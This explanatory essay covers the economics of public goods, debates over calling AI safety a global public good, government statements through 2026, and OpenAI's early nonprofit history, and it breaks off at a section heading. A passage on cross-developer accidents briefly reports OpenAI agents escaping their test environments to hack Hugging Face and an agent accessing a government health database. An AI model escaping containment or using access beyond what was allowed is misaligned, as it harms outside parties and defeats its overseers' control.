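# Nonprofit AI safety research and the idea of AI as a global public good

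## Public goods, free riding and what a nonprofit is

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. The companies that build the systems do much of it, and charities, universities and state institutes do it too. Some researchers, organisations and governments now describe the results, or AI itself, as a global public good, meaning that the benefits reach people everywhere, whether or not they helped to pay.

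People who use that description usually argue that markets will supply too little safety research, because whoever pays for it gets only a small fraction of the benefit. They conclude that organizations that do not answer to investors should supply it. The claim about markets is textbook economics, but the conclusion about who should supply the research is much less secure, since companies, governments and international consortia can all supply public goods, and nonprofits have problems of their own. Economists and lawyers worked out most of the relevant theory between the 1950s and the 1980s, with lighthouses and hospitals in mind.

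### Four kinds of good

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can, in practice, shut out people who have not paid. Together, these properties give four categories, each shown here with an everyday example and an AI example.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: a loaf of bread; an hour of computing time on an AI chip | Club good: a subscription television channel; safety findings that a company shares only with its partners |
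| Non-excludable | Common good: fish in the open sea; the questions in a published AI test, which stop measuring ability once developers train their models on them | Public good: street lighting; a published method for catching an AI model in a lie |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives international examples of private goods (oil reserves), club goods (satellite networks), common-pool resources (ocean fish stocks) and public goods (a stable climate). It also describes computing power, research money and specialist staff as rival and excludable, while the knowledge safety research produces is often close to a public good. A laboratory that gives its findings away therefore still has to compete for its inputs with buyers who intend to sell what they make.

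Knowledge is non-rival by nature, but whether people can be excluded from it depends on what its owner does. A company that discovers a safety technique can publish it, patent it or keep it secret, and only publication makes it a public good straight away. Blomquist and colleagues expect such techniques to spread through the field eventually, whatever the company does. The safety a technique brings can be a public good even if the technique itself is not, because if a trade secret prevents an AI disaster, people who never paid for the secret are protected too.

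### How much research ten developers would buy

For a private good such as bread, the right amount is easy to state. A buyer goes on buying until one more loaf is worth just what it costs, and nobody else's opinion of the loaf matters, because, as *Pure and Impure Public Goods* has it, your bread is worth nothing to anyone else at the margin. With a public good everyone consumes the same unit at once, so everyone's benefit from that unit counts. The economist Paul Samuelson gave this its standard mathematical form in 1954, crediting the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Samuelson's condition for the best amount of a public good is

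MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is one person's marginal benefit (the value to that person of one more unit) and MC is the marginal cost of producing it.

Suppose ten AI developers all use a shared pool of published safety research. If the pool holds G units, each developer gains 2√G from it, and each unit costs 1 to whoever pays for it. The numbers are invented, and the square root is used only to make each additional unit less valuable than the last. One more unit is worth 1/√G to each developer, the derivative of 2√G.

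A developer acting alone pays for more research as long as its own gain from another unit, 1/√G, is greater than the unit's cost of 1, so it stops at G = 1. Because G is the total, none of the ten developers has a reason to add to the pool once it holds one unit, whoever paid for it. Samuelson's condition instead sets the sum of all ten gains equal to the cost, so 10/√G = 1 and G = 100.

The ten developers are much better off at G = 100 than at G = 1. At G = 1 they spend 1 and gain 20 in total, a net gain of 19, or an average of 1.9 each. At G = 100 they spend 100 and gain 200, a net gain of 100. If they split that spending evenly, each pays 10 and gains 20, a net gain of 10.

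They would all agree to that, and each would then want to break the agreement. If one developer withholds its 10 while the other nine keep paying, the pool falls to 90 and that developer still gains about 19. Because it has spent nothing, its net gain rises from 10 to about 19. This is free riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. In a trade between two people, the cheated side can walk away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the difficulty arises in larger groups, where the members who still cooperate cannot punish a free rider by withdrawing without harming themselves. Here, the nine would have to cut research that they use.

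Numbers make it worse. Twenty developers acting alone would also stop at G = 1, while their joint optimum is 400.

By the same arithmetic, if an outside donor pays for half a unit of research, the developers pay for only the other half and the total is still one unit. The donor has saved them money and added no research. Only what the donor gives beyond the first unit increases the total. Real developers are surely less calculating than this. They may want the prestige of a published result or care about the problem, and experimenters generally find less free riding than the standard theory predicts. Still, it is fair to ask any philanthropist whether a gift adds research or replaces research that someone else would have bought.

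### When one member gains far more

If one developer gains ten times as much as each of the others (20√G rather than 2√G), an extra unit is worth 10/√G to it. It therefore keeps contributing until G = 100, where that value falls to 1. The other nine contribute nothing and gain 20 each.

Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough to supply the good even if it must bear the whole cost. The ten equal developers technically qualify, since any of them would buy the first unit alone, but the idea is more interesting when one member's stake is large enough for it to supply a substantial amount. The group then gets 100 units, still short of the optimum of 361, where 19/√G = 1 with everyone's gains counted. This is a much larger share of the optimum than the equal developers reach, with 1 unit out of 100.

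Privileged groups matter more between countries. A state can tax its citizens to pay for an army or a lighthouse, but as the economist Scott Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), no world government can tax states, so any arrangement among them has to rely on its members' own incentives. Sometimes one country's incentive is enough. Barrett gives the example of the polio vaccine, from which the United States stood to gain more than the whole cost of supplying it. No country has enough incentive to pay alone for fighting diseases confined to poor countries, and Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest.

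Blomquist and colleagues think powerful states might act as the large member for AI safety, setting and enforcing standards mainly for their own benefit. They add that great powers acting separately may also push each other to race, which would reduce whatever good they supplied.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

So far we have assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways, and that the way they combine affects how bad the free riding is.

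Under the sum rule, the amount of the good is the total of what everyone contributes. Limiting climate change is an example, since the concentration of greenhouse gases depends on the world's combined emissions. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful deflection would save everybody and a second would add nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Barrett's essay *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in the magazine *Resources*, gives the example of smallpox, whose last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people nearby, Barrett argues, the disease would still be with us. Barrett doubts that the world could repeat this success after Somalia's government collapsed in 1991.

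The outcome for the ten equal developers depends heavily on which of these rules applies. The first case is the weakest link, where each developer's net gain is 2√g minus its own effort, and g is the smallest effort among the ten. The best common level is g = 1, and a developer that trusts the others to reach 1 wants to reach it too, so self-interest and the common interest coincide. This can fail if trust is missing, because a developer that expects one of the others to stop at 0.2 has no reason to do more than 0.2 itself.

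With a best-shot good, the joint optimum is again 100, but one developer has to do all of it, at a cost of 100 for a private gain of 20. It won't do this unless the others compensate it. Otherwise, it might do one unit's worth, or all ten developers might wait for someone else to start.

Hirshleifer's general result follows the same pattern. Compared with the sum rule, undersupply is considerably milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in turn-taking experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The results strongly confirmed the theory's predictions, with free riding lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

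This seems to conflict with Barrett's confidence that somebody would pay to deflect the asteroid, but both can be true. A country facing extinction gains more from deflection than it costs, so it would act alone if it had to. Many discoveries are worth their cost to all countries together but not to any single one, so countries have to pool money, as European governments did under the 1953 treaty that founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Barrett thinks such all-or-nothing projects are usually easier to arrange than open-ended efforts such as cutting emissions.

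### Why nonprofits exist

None of this yet calls for a nonprofit. A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay its managers well, but it may not give the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit does not have to supply public goods. It may, for example, run a hospital and charge for every bed.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann built the leading theory of nonprofits on that rule in 1980. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, summarise the theory before disputing it. In some trades, buyers cannot judge what they are getting. A patient in an emergency cannot shop around, and a family choosing a nursing home sees little of what happens there. An owner who keeps the profits has a reason to cut corners where such buyers will not notice. Hansmann called this contract failure, and argued that buyers trust a nonprofit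 more because nobody in charge can keep the money saved by cutting corners. The theory extends to anyone who pays for a service that other people receive. Donors to AI safety research are in roughly that position, and few of them can tell a sound result from one that only looks impressive.

Scholars dispute how much reassurance the rule gives. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, accepted a version of contract failure for donors but thought Hansmann was wrong to treat donors and customers alike, because nonprofits that serve customers solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms. This is plausible, because the rule removes one motive for cheating but leaves the desire for salary, reputation and an easy life.

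Hwang and Lund argue that contract failure is "not the whole story", since nonprofits also thrive where buyers can easily judge what they are buying. For example, a foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, and buyers can judge beer for themselves. Hwang and Lund propose that a definite purpose can serve some of the functions of shareholders by giving managers a direction and staff a reason to try. They open with Anthropic, an AI company whose founders gave control to a charitable trust. Some of their evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, but they also cite figures on American hospitals. About 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, and the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. Staying open is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that an organization is right or careful.

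Burton Weisbrod's theory deals more directly with public goods. Weisbrod (1972), in *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, imagined seven voters who want different amounts of a public good and all pay the same tax for each unit of it. Under majority rule, the government supplies the amount the middle voter wants, so three voters pay for more than they want and the other three want more than they get.

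The three who want more have several options. They can move elsewhere or set up a smaller local government. They can buy a private substitute, such as ship's radar instead of a lighthouse, though private buyers tend to choose what serves them and ignore the benefit to others. Or they can form a voluntary organisation and pay for more of the public good themselves. On this account, nonprofits serve minorities who want more of a public good than the majority does, and they should often provide it before the state does. Weisbrod offered suggestive evidence from 16th-century England, where private charities paid for schools, hospitals, bridges and harbour works while the government supplied few civilian services.

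People who worry about AI more than the median voter roughly correspond to voters five to seven in Weisbrod's diagram. For a global public good, the gap should be wider than in the diagram, because a country's voters have little reason to count what foreigners gain. The theory is hard to test, however. Salamon and Toepler (2015) observe in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation* that it predicts more nonprofits in more diverse societies, and that virtually every society is diverse in some respect. Weisbrod also recognised that voluntary organisations face free riders too, and thought that social pressure and the satisfaction of giving only partly make up for their inability to tax.

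### Where nonprofits fall short

Lester Salamon, a scholar of the nonprofit sector, agreed that voluntary organizations tend to act first, because a few determined people can start one, while a government needs a majority to pass a law. He also listed four "voluntary failures" that limit what these organizations can achieve.

The most obvious weakness is insufficiency, meaning that donations are too small and too unreliable for the size of the problem. The nondistribution constraint makes this worse, because an organisation that cannot pay out profits cannot sell shares in them either. People trust nonprofits because of this constraint, but it also rules out the cheapest way to raise a very large sum, which matters a good deal in a field that needs expensive computing. Particularism is the tendency of donors and organisations to favour particular groups or places and leave others uncovered.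 In research, the equivalent is favouring particular problems.

Salamon used "paternalism" to mean that recipients get help as a gift from people with money, not as a right they can claim, so donors end up setting the priorities. Amateurism is a shortage of professional skill in organisations that rely on volunteers. It applies more to a soup kitchen than to an AI laboratory, but a laboratory that cannot pay enough to keep its specialists ends up with a similar shortage.

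Salamon did not see these failures as an argument against nonprofits. Salamon and Toepler pair each one with a corresponding strength of government, which can tax, create entitlements, set priorities by vote and enforce professional standards. They conclude that the two sectors should work in partnership, and report that by the late 1980s American nonprofits received about four times as much money from government as from private charity. Government funding can support a research body whose appeal rests on its independence, but it could also weaken that independence.

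### Independent of whom

The nondistribution constraint makes a nonprofit independent of investors who expect a return, but not of anyone else. A nonprofit that relies on one foundation's grants still has to consider what that foundation wants to hear. It lacks funding independence, the ability to choose questions and publish results without putting its income at risk. An endowment would provide this independence, and a wide range of donors would provide it to some extent.

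A government institute has no investors and may need no donors, but ministers can cut its budget or change its remit after an election. Mixed funding spreads these risks without removing them. LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, has no shareholders, but it still needs the goodwill of the donors and two governments that back it.

Independence from the companies under study is harder to get, because money is only part of it. An evaluator who refuses all payment from an AI company can still need its permission to examine an unreleased model, along with technical details and computing power that only the company can provide. This access dependence can make a researcher hesitate over a harsh report, just as a grant can. A tenured professor on a public stipend may be free of it, and of investors and donors, but for that reason may never get to examine the internals of a frontier model, one of the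 most capable general-purpose systems of its day.

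## The claim that AI, or AI safety, is a global public good

In September 2024, two groups of scientists issued statements, about two weeks apart, that used the phrase "global public good". The group that met in Venice applied it to AI safety, while the group that signed in New York, after a meeting at the United Nations, applied it to AI. These are different claims, and people who make either one often add that governments ought to treat AI as a public good, whether or not it meets the economic definition.

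### Testing the three claims

A closed AI model, which its developer runs on its own machines and sells access to, is not a public good. It is excludable, because the developer can refuse anyone an account, and rival, because every answer uses chip time that another customer could have had.

A model with downloadable weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) fits the definition of a public good better. One person's download leaves the file intact for the next, and once enough people hold copies the developer cannot take them back, so the weights are a public good in the strict sense. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. But the ability to use the weights at scale is not a public good, because it requires chips, electricity and skilled staff,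 all of which are rival and excludable.

Governments can exclude people too. Blomquist and colleagues cite American moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology abroad, which they think could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

The claim about safety knowledge is much stronger, provided that the knowledge is published. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, Wei Kai of a Chinese government research institute said that third-party testers provide a public good because they can reduce the industry's safety costs, according to Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise that hosted the forum. He is right about testers who publish their results, but those who report confidentially to a single client are selling an ordinary service.

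"AI safety" can also mean a result, a world in which AI causes no catastrophe, as distinct from the knowledge. This result is as pure a public good as a stable climate. Blomquist and colleagues call it the core good, and call the standards, tests and techniques its tools. They accept that a tool may be rival or excludable even when the core good is neither. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people showing that the result is a public good and then assuming that the tools are too.

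The third claim is a recommendation, so the definition of a public good can't refute it. Governments often decide to make things public, for example by removing the toll from a bridge. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for publicly run AI, lists "Permanent Public Goods" as a feature of the systems it wants, and the certifiers of digital public goods likewise judge how somebody has chosen to release a system. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, looks for an option between market and state, in which the communities that produce and depend on data, models and computing power manage them together. The market view treats all three as private goods, which is mostly correct for computing power today. Whether computing power should remain a private good is a political question, and the fact that safety benefits everyone does not settle it.

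### Who has said what

The Venice meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists among the participants the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, and governance scholars such as Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants argued that safety needs to be recognised as a global public good because the risks are global. This follows if "safety" means avoiding a global catastrophe, since nobody can opt out of one, but it doesn't show that any particular safety technique is a public good.

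The signatories wanted national authorities to agree on emergency measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and setting tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). Developers of the most capable models would have to present a safety case, an analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories also wanted independent researchers to develop ways to check what developers, and eventually states, claim about their systems.

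In the third proposal, the signatories wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to pay for safety research, so that it stays independent, through funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. A later passage adds corporations as contributors, which is slightly inconsistent with the first passage. The signatories gave no percentage. At the Shanghai forum two months earlier, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, had suggested devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety, and the law professor Ji Weidong had supported one third.

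The New York text is *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Institute for Advanced Study. Twenty-one researchers and policy experts signed it on 22 September, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, names Bengio and Alondra Nelson as its co-sponsors. Blomquist and colleagues read it as treating scientific knowledge as the public good, but the declaration applies the phrase to AI, in the heading of the third of its ten points, "Fostering AI as a global public good". The text below that heading concerns beneficial systems, human rights and the UN's development goals, while scientific cooperation and open research come under other points. The heading seems to use "public good" to mean little more than "good for the public", since the signatories included senior people at Google, IBM and Alibaba, who presumably did not mean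 that their employers should stop charging for AI.

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI used the term more precisely in *Governing AI for Humanity*, also from September 2024. In a passage that Blomquist and colleagues quote, it argued that pooling scientific knowledge globally allows "joint investment in a global public good". Pooled, published knowledge meets the definition. The body recommended an international scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards, a network to build skills in poorer countries and a global fund. The panel now exists. By July 2026 more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a skills network, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was about to present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

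Chinese academics and officials released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treats the capacity to govern as the shared good, because one country can learn from another's rules without using them up. This is true of written regulations but not of regulators who understand frontier models, because they can't work for two governments at once.

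These documents are less independent than they look. Bengio took part in Venice, co-sponsored the declaration in New York and spoke at the Shanghai forum. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, signed the declaration and is a co-author of Blomquist's paper. The repetition is stronger evidence that a well-connected group found the phrase useful than that there is wide agreement.

### A public good as something a state gives

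Chinese officials and scholars often use the phrase in another sense, to mean something a country contributes to others. In 2023 President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for managing the technology. China Daily (2024) called the initiative "an important public good that China offers the world". Jiang's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* lists it under "Providing public good", along with a 2024 plan to help other countries build AI skills. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good. A new governance centre in Shanghai aims to deliver "a broad range of international public goods", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

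A set of principles easily meets the economist's definition of a public good, since anyone can read it and nobody uses it up. It is also about the cheapest public good a state can supply. The open models are a more substantial contribution. *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the political argument that comes with them as a pitch for open AI in the developing world combined with criticism of American export controls. The motive doesn't affect whether released weights are a public good, but it does affect whether the supply will last, because a developer that can't recall an old model can still keep the next one closed.

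### How governments spoke in 2026

In July 2026, Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference and announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He asked how to achieve AI for all "when the divide keeps widening" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Leaders of smaller countries took up this theme. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said emerging economies must contribute to AI's future and not only consume technology from elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026). Guterres told the same audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and noted that a third of humanity is still offline.

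Earlier that month, the UN had held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva open to every member state. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country makes such a forum legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Other gatherings have had the same difficulty. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was endorsed by 91 countries and international organisations, but it is voluntary and non-binding, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports.

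At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

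The United States rejects the third claim, about how to govern AI, but does not dispute the other two. A government can accept that everyone benefits from safe AI and still prefer to act alone, much as one country might pay for a vaccine that protects others. Trump said the United States would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely. The United States also reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents that month, so refusing global governance did not rule out all cooperation.

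President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted more international oversight, but he also wanted each region to have its own computing power and language models. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him on the need to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". His position treats AI as a good that others can withhold, because a region would not need its own supply if nobody could deny it access.

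### Seven framings

The fullest attempt to examine the public-good framing is a paper by Blomquist and colleagues, published in March 2025 with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its sixteen authors come from universities and research groups in several countries, including China and the United States. They recommend no specific policy and note that not all of them agree with every point.

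The paper identifies seven things that people might mean by the global public good in AI. Four come from the 2024 statements, and participants in a workshop that December added human agency, the safety knowledge commons and beneficial AI systems. The first two columns of the table below follow the paper, and the third applies the definitions of rivalry and excludability.

| Framing | The good to supply | How it fares |
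|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | Passes as a result; a developer can keep the techniques secret |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of what AI can do and what it risks | Passes once published |
| Governance capabilities | Effective systems for governing AI | Rules are free to copy; skilled regulators are scarce |
| Development infrastructure | A fair capacity to develop AI | Mostly fails, since computing power and training places are rival and excludable |
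| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | Closer to a right; a state can protect its own citizens and neglect others |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Passes for written findings, fails for experts' time |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Depends on the owner: open weights pass, paid services fail |

The paper applies a looser test than this. For example, it calls development infrastructure non-excludable on the grounds that basic AI capabilities are available to all and development resources are openly accessible. That describes an owner who has chosen to share, or a world the authors would like to see. The owner of a data centre can still lock others out. Similarly, the paper often supports non-rivalry by pointing out that a standard improves as more people adopt it. This is true of many standards and is a good reason to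 spread them, but non-rivalry doesn't require it.

The authors know that the seven candidates overlap, and they don't choose between them. They suggest thinking in layers, with technical safety at the bottom, knowledge above it and institutions on top, and they find something rival or excludable in each layer. They hoped to find an equivalent of "clean air", a simple phrase that could move the public to act, but concluded that no single phrase could do this for AI. They think human agency is one of the promising candidates. It may well be a better slogan than the others, but it fits the economic definition of a public good less well.

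They also argue for starting locally. Nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or regional rules, often after an accident such as the one at Three Mile Island, and international standards followed. This is a reasonable reading of the history, and starting locally keeps clear who is responsible at each level. But this approach depends on early accidents being small enough to learn from. They themselves warn that the chance to correct mistakes may shrink or disappear once advanced systems are in use, and they do not really resolve the tension between that warning and a gradual approach.

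### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

Blomquist and colleagues apply each of the three rules for combining contributions to a different part of the problem. Shared standards for assessing safety follow the sum rule because they need many contributors, as the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals did. Blomquist and colleagues worry here about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules. Basic safety capacity and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. Research breakthroughs, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, follow the best-shot rule, so it makes sense to concentrate resources on them and then distribute the result.

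A single safety method can fall under two of these rules at different stages. Finding the method is a best-shot problem, since one laboratory's success is enough. But a published method protects nobody until developers use it, and at that stage protection depends most on the least careful developer.

Suppose that each of ten developers has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that a newly published method cuts this to 0.5% for any developer that uses it. The numbers are invented, and the accidents are independent of one another. The chance of at least one accident is then:

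- 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if nobody adopts the method;
- 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, if all ten adopt it;
- 1 − (0.995⁹ × 0.95), or about 9%, if nine adopt it and one refuses.

If one developer refuses, the risk nearly doubles for everybody. But this is not a true weakest-link good, because the nine careful developers still remove most of the danger.

If the tenth developer is instead reckless, with a 50% chance of an accident, the total risk is about 52% when the other nine adopt the method and about 68% when they don't. Their adoption helps much less than before, and the benefit shrinks to zero as the tenth developer's risk approaches certainty. So "weakest link" is accurate when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest, and an exaggeration when they are all roughly alike. Partial adoption is worth having in most cases.

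An accident at one developer can affect outsiders. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Neither victim could have prevented the failure by running its own models more carefully.

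Free riding should be mild under the weakest-link rule, at least among equal developers who trust one another. But real developers are unequal, and one that thinks the danger is slight, or expects a large reward for releasing first, may decide that a safety method is not worth adopting, however careful its rivals are. A laboratory that discovers the method can make it easier to adopt by publishing it, writing free software and helping others install it. But the laboratory cannot force anyone to use the method, whether it is a nonprofit, a company or a university.

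States have some of that power. The Venice signatories proposed that governments make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards, and that they require safety cases for the most capable models. The market condition would affect a foreign developer that wants customers in those countries, but not one content to sell only at home. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment and another of Blomquist's co-authors, suggested a less demanding approach at the Shanghai forum, which he called "safety in parallel" as opposed to "safety by agreement". American and Chinese experts would first compare best practices, which could make a high-level agreement easier to reach later. Parallel action could achieve a good deal if each government wants its own developers to be safe even without an agreement, but it would do little about a government that prefers speed.

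### Objections

Blomquist and colleagues see a central tension in calling AI safety a global public good. People now reasonably hold the leading developers and states responsible for the safety of what they build, but they could escape that responsibility if it is seen as shared by everyone.

The reply is that calling something a public good describes who benefits and leaves open who should pay. Clean air is a public good, yet most people would expect a factory to stop polluting before they expected donors to buy it a filter. Some AI safety work is like the filter. A developer that releases a dangerous model puts others at risk, and the natural remedy is to hold the developer responsible for that risk, as the Venice signatories would by placing the burden of proof on the developer. The case for public or charitable money is much stronger for other safety work, such as basic research that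 no single developer has made necessary, because there is no obvious party to charge for it. The objection does succeed against anyone who uses the phrase for both kinds of work at once.

Companies might also invest less if the world expects them to pay the costs themselves and give the results away. Blomquist and colleagues also raise this problem and conclude that any scheme has to share the costs fairly. Outside funding for basic research would address part of the problem.

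### When safety work makes models more capable

Another objection is what Blomquist and colleagues describe as a "safety-capability paradox": safety measures often need advanced technical abilities, and developing those abilities can make AI systems more powerful. For example, interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, can help people supervise the model but also build a stronger one. If so, a laboratory that publishes its safety findings may be providing both a public good and a hazard.

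The paper divides safety work into two groups. The first can advance without adding much capability, and includes tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents and mechanisms for shutting a system down. The second is hard to separate from capability, and includes technical alignment research, improvements in reliability and methods for supervising systems at scale. Evaluation appears in both groups, with ordinary testing protocols in the first and evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning in the second. This suggests that a laboratory can't avoid the problem by choosing a field that sounds safe, and has to judge each result individually.

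The overlap also encourages "safety-washing", in which developers present advances in capability as safety work. Donors who can't tell the two apart can be misled, much like the donors Hansmann describes, who pay for a service they cannot inspect. A nonprofit has no shareholders urging it to pursue more profitable capabilities, but its staff can still be mistaken about what their work will do.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive findings selectively, perhaps through trusted intermediaries. This may be wise, but it has a drawback that they don't fully explain. A finding that only approved partners can see is a club good, so somebody must decide who joins the club. A developer outside it, possibly the reckless one from the example above, gets neither the capability nor the safety method. The verification methods that the Venice signatories wanted seem better suited to open publication,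 because their main use is to check claims about a system rather than to improve it.

### Whose good, and on whose terms

Other objections draw on the politics of climate change, where critics have argued that neutral-sounding international frameworks can impose uniform duties for a problem that some countries did far more than others to create. Blomquist and colleagues see the same danger in AI. A few countries build the most advanced systems, while safety requirements could slow development in countries that have barely begun to benefit. Those countries also tend to have the least say over the requirements.

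Climate negotiators answered with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but richer and more polluting ones have more. The principle would apply fairly naturally to AI, with the heaviest duties on whoever trains the most capable models. Blomquist and colleagues are rightly unconvinced by those who argue that the distribution of burdens matters less because safe AI will eventually enrich everyone. A government can't ask its citizens to give up present benefits and a say in the rules for a promise of future abundance.

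The language of global public goods can help a powerful state when it gives things away as well as when it sets rules. A government that describes its models and initiatives as gifts to the world may gain influence over the countries that come to depend on them. Those countries may still be better off with the models than without them, and open weights leave them freer than a paid service that the supplier can cut off.

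The last objection is to the economic theory itself. Public-good theory starts from market failure. Critics such as Nivedita Saksena, who wrote about COVID-19 vaccines and whom Blomquist and colleagues cite, think this starting point gives the state too small a role, that of repairing markets, and draws attention away from unequal access. The knowledge of how to make a vaccine is non-rival, but each dose protects one person, and publishing the recipe does not supply clinics with doses. Someone who asks only whether the world has produced enough knowledge will overlook the people who never got a dose.

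Defenders can answer that the theory of public goods is meant to explain why too little of something gets made and does not address who has a right to it. People can use the theory for that purpose and argue about rights separately, as Guterres did in Shanghai when he called for human control over life-and-death decisions. But the critics are right that calling AI a public good does not give anyone access to it. Computing power, training and electricity are rival, and a country that lacks them needs somebody to pay for its share. The proposed global fund for AI would be one way to do that, and the case for it rests much more on fairness and development than on the theory of public goods.

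## OpenAI, a nonprofit that came to control a company

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A nonprofit still controls the company, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but now owns only about a quarter of it. Some people take OpenAI's history as proof that a charity cannot build frontier models and stay true to its purpose, while OpenAI presents it as the way to give a charity enough money to have a significant effect.

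### A billion dollars, mostly promised

OpenAI's founders promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in a launch announcement quoted in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015). They also promised to make their advances public. People now recommend a similar arrangement for AI safety.

The backers, who included Elon Musk and Amazon, announced $1 billion in donations, but OpenAI later put the total it received at about $130.5 million. Accounts of Musk's share differ. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million.

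OpenAI could not raise enough money from donations, a problem Salamon called philanthropic insufficiency. This hurt OpenAI more than it would hurt most charities, because it had to compete with Google to buy chips and hire researchers.

### Profit with a ceiling

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI said at the time that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and skilled staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission.

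OpenAI called the new form "capped-profit". Investors and employees got stakes that paid out only up to a limit, which was 100 times the original investment for the first investors. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also governed the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The nondistribution constraint still applied to the nonprofit but not to its subsidiary. Charities commonly own businesses, but this subsidiary employed the researchers and did the research, so the people doing the charity's main work now stood to gain from commercial success.

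OpenAI also became less open. It withheld GPT-4's size, training data and methods from its 2023 technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. The company released some models with downloadable weights in August 2025 but has kept its strongest models closed.

### Five days in November 2023

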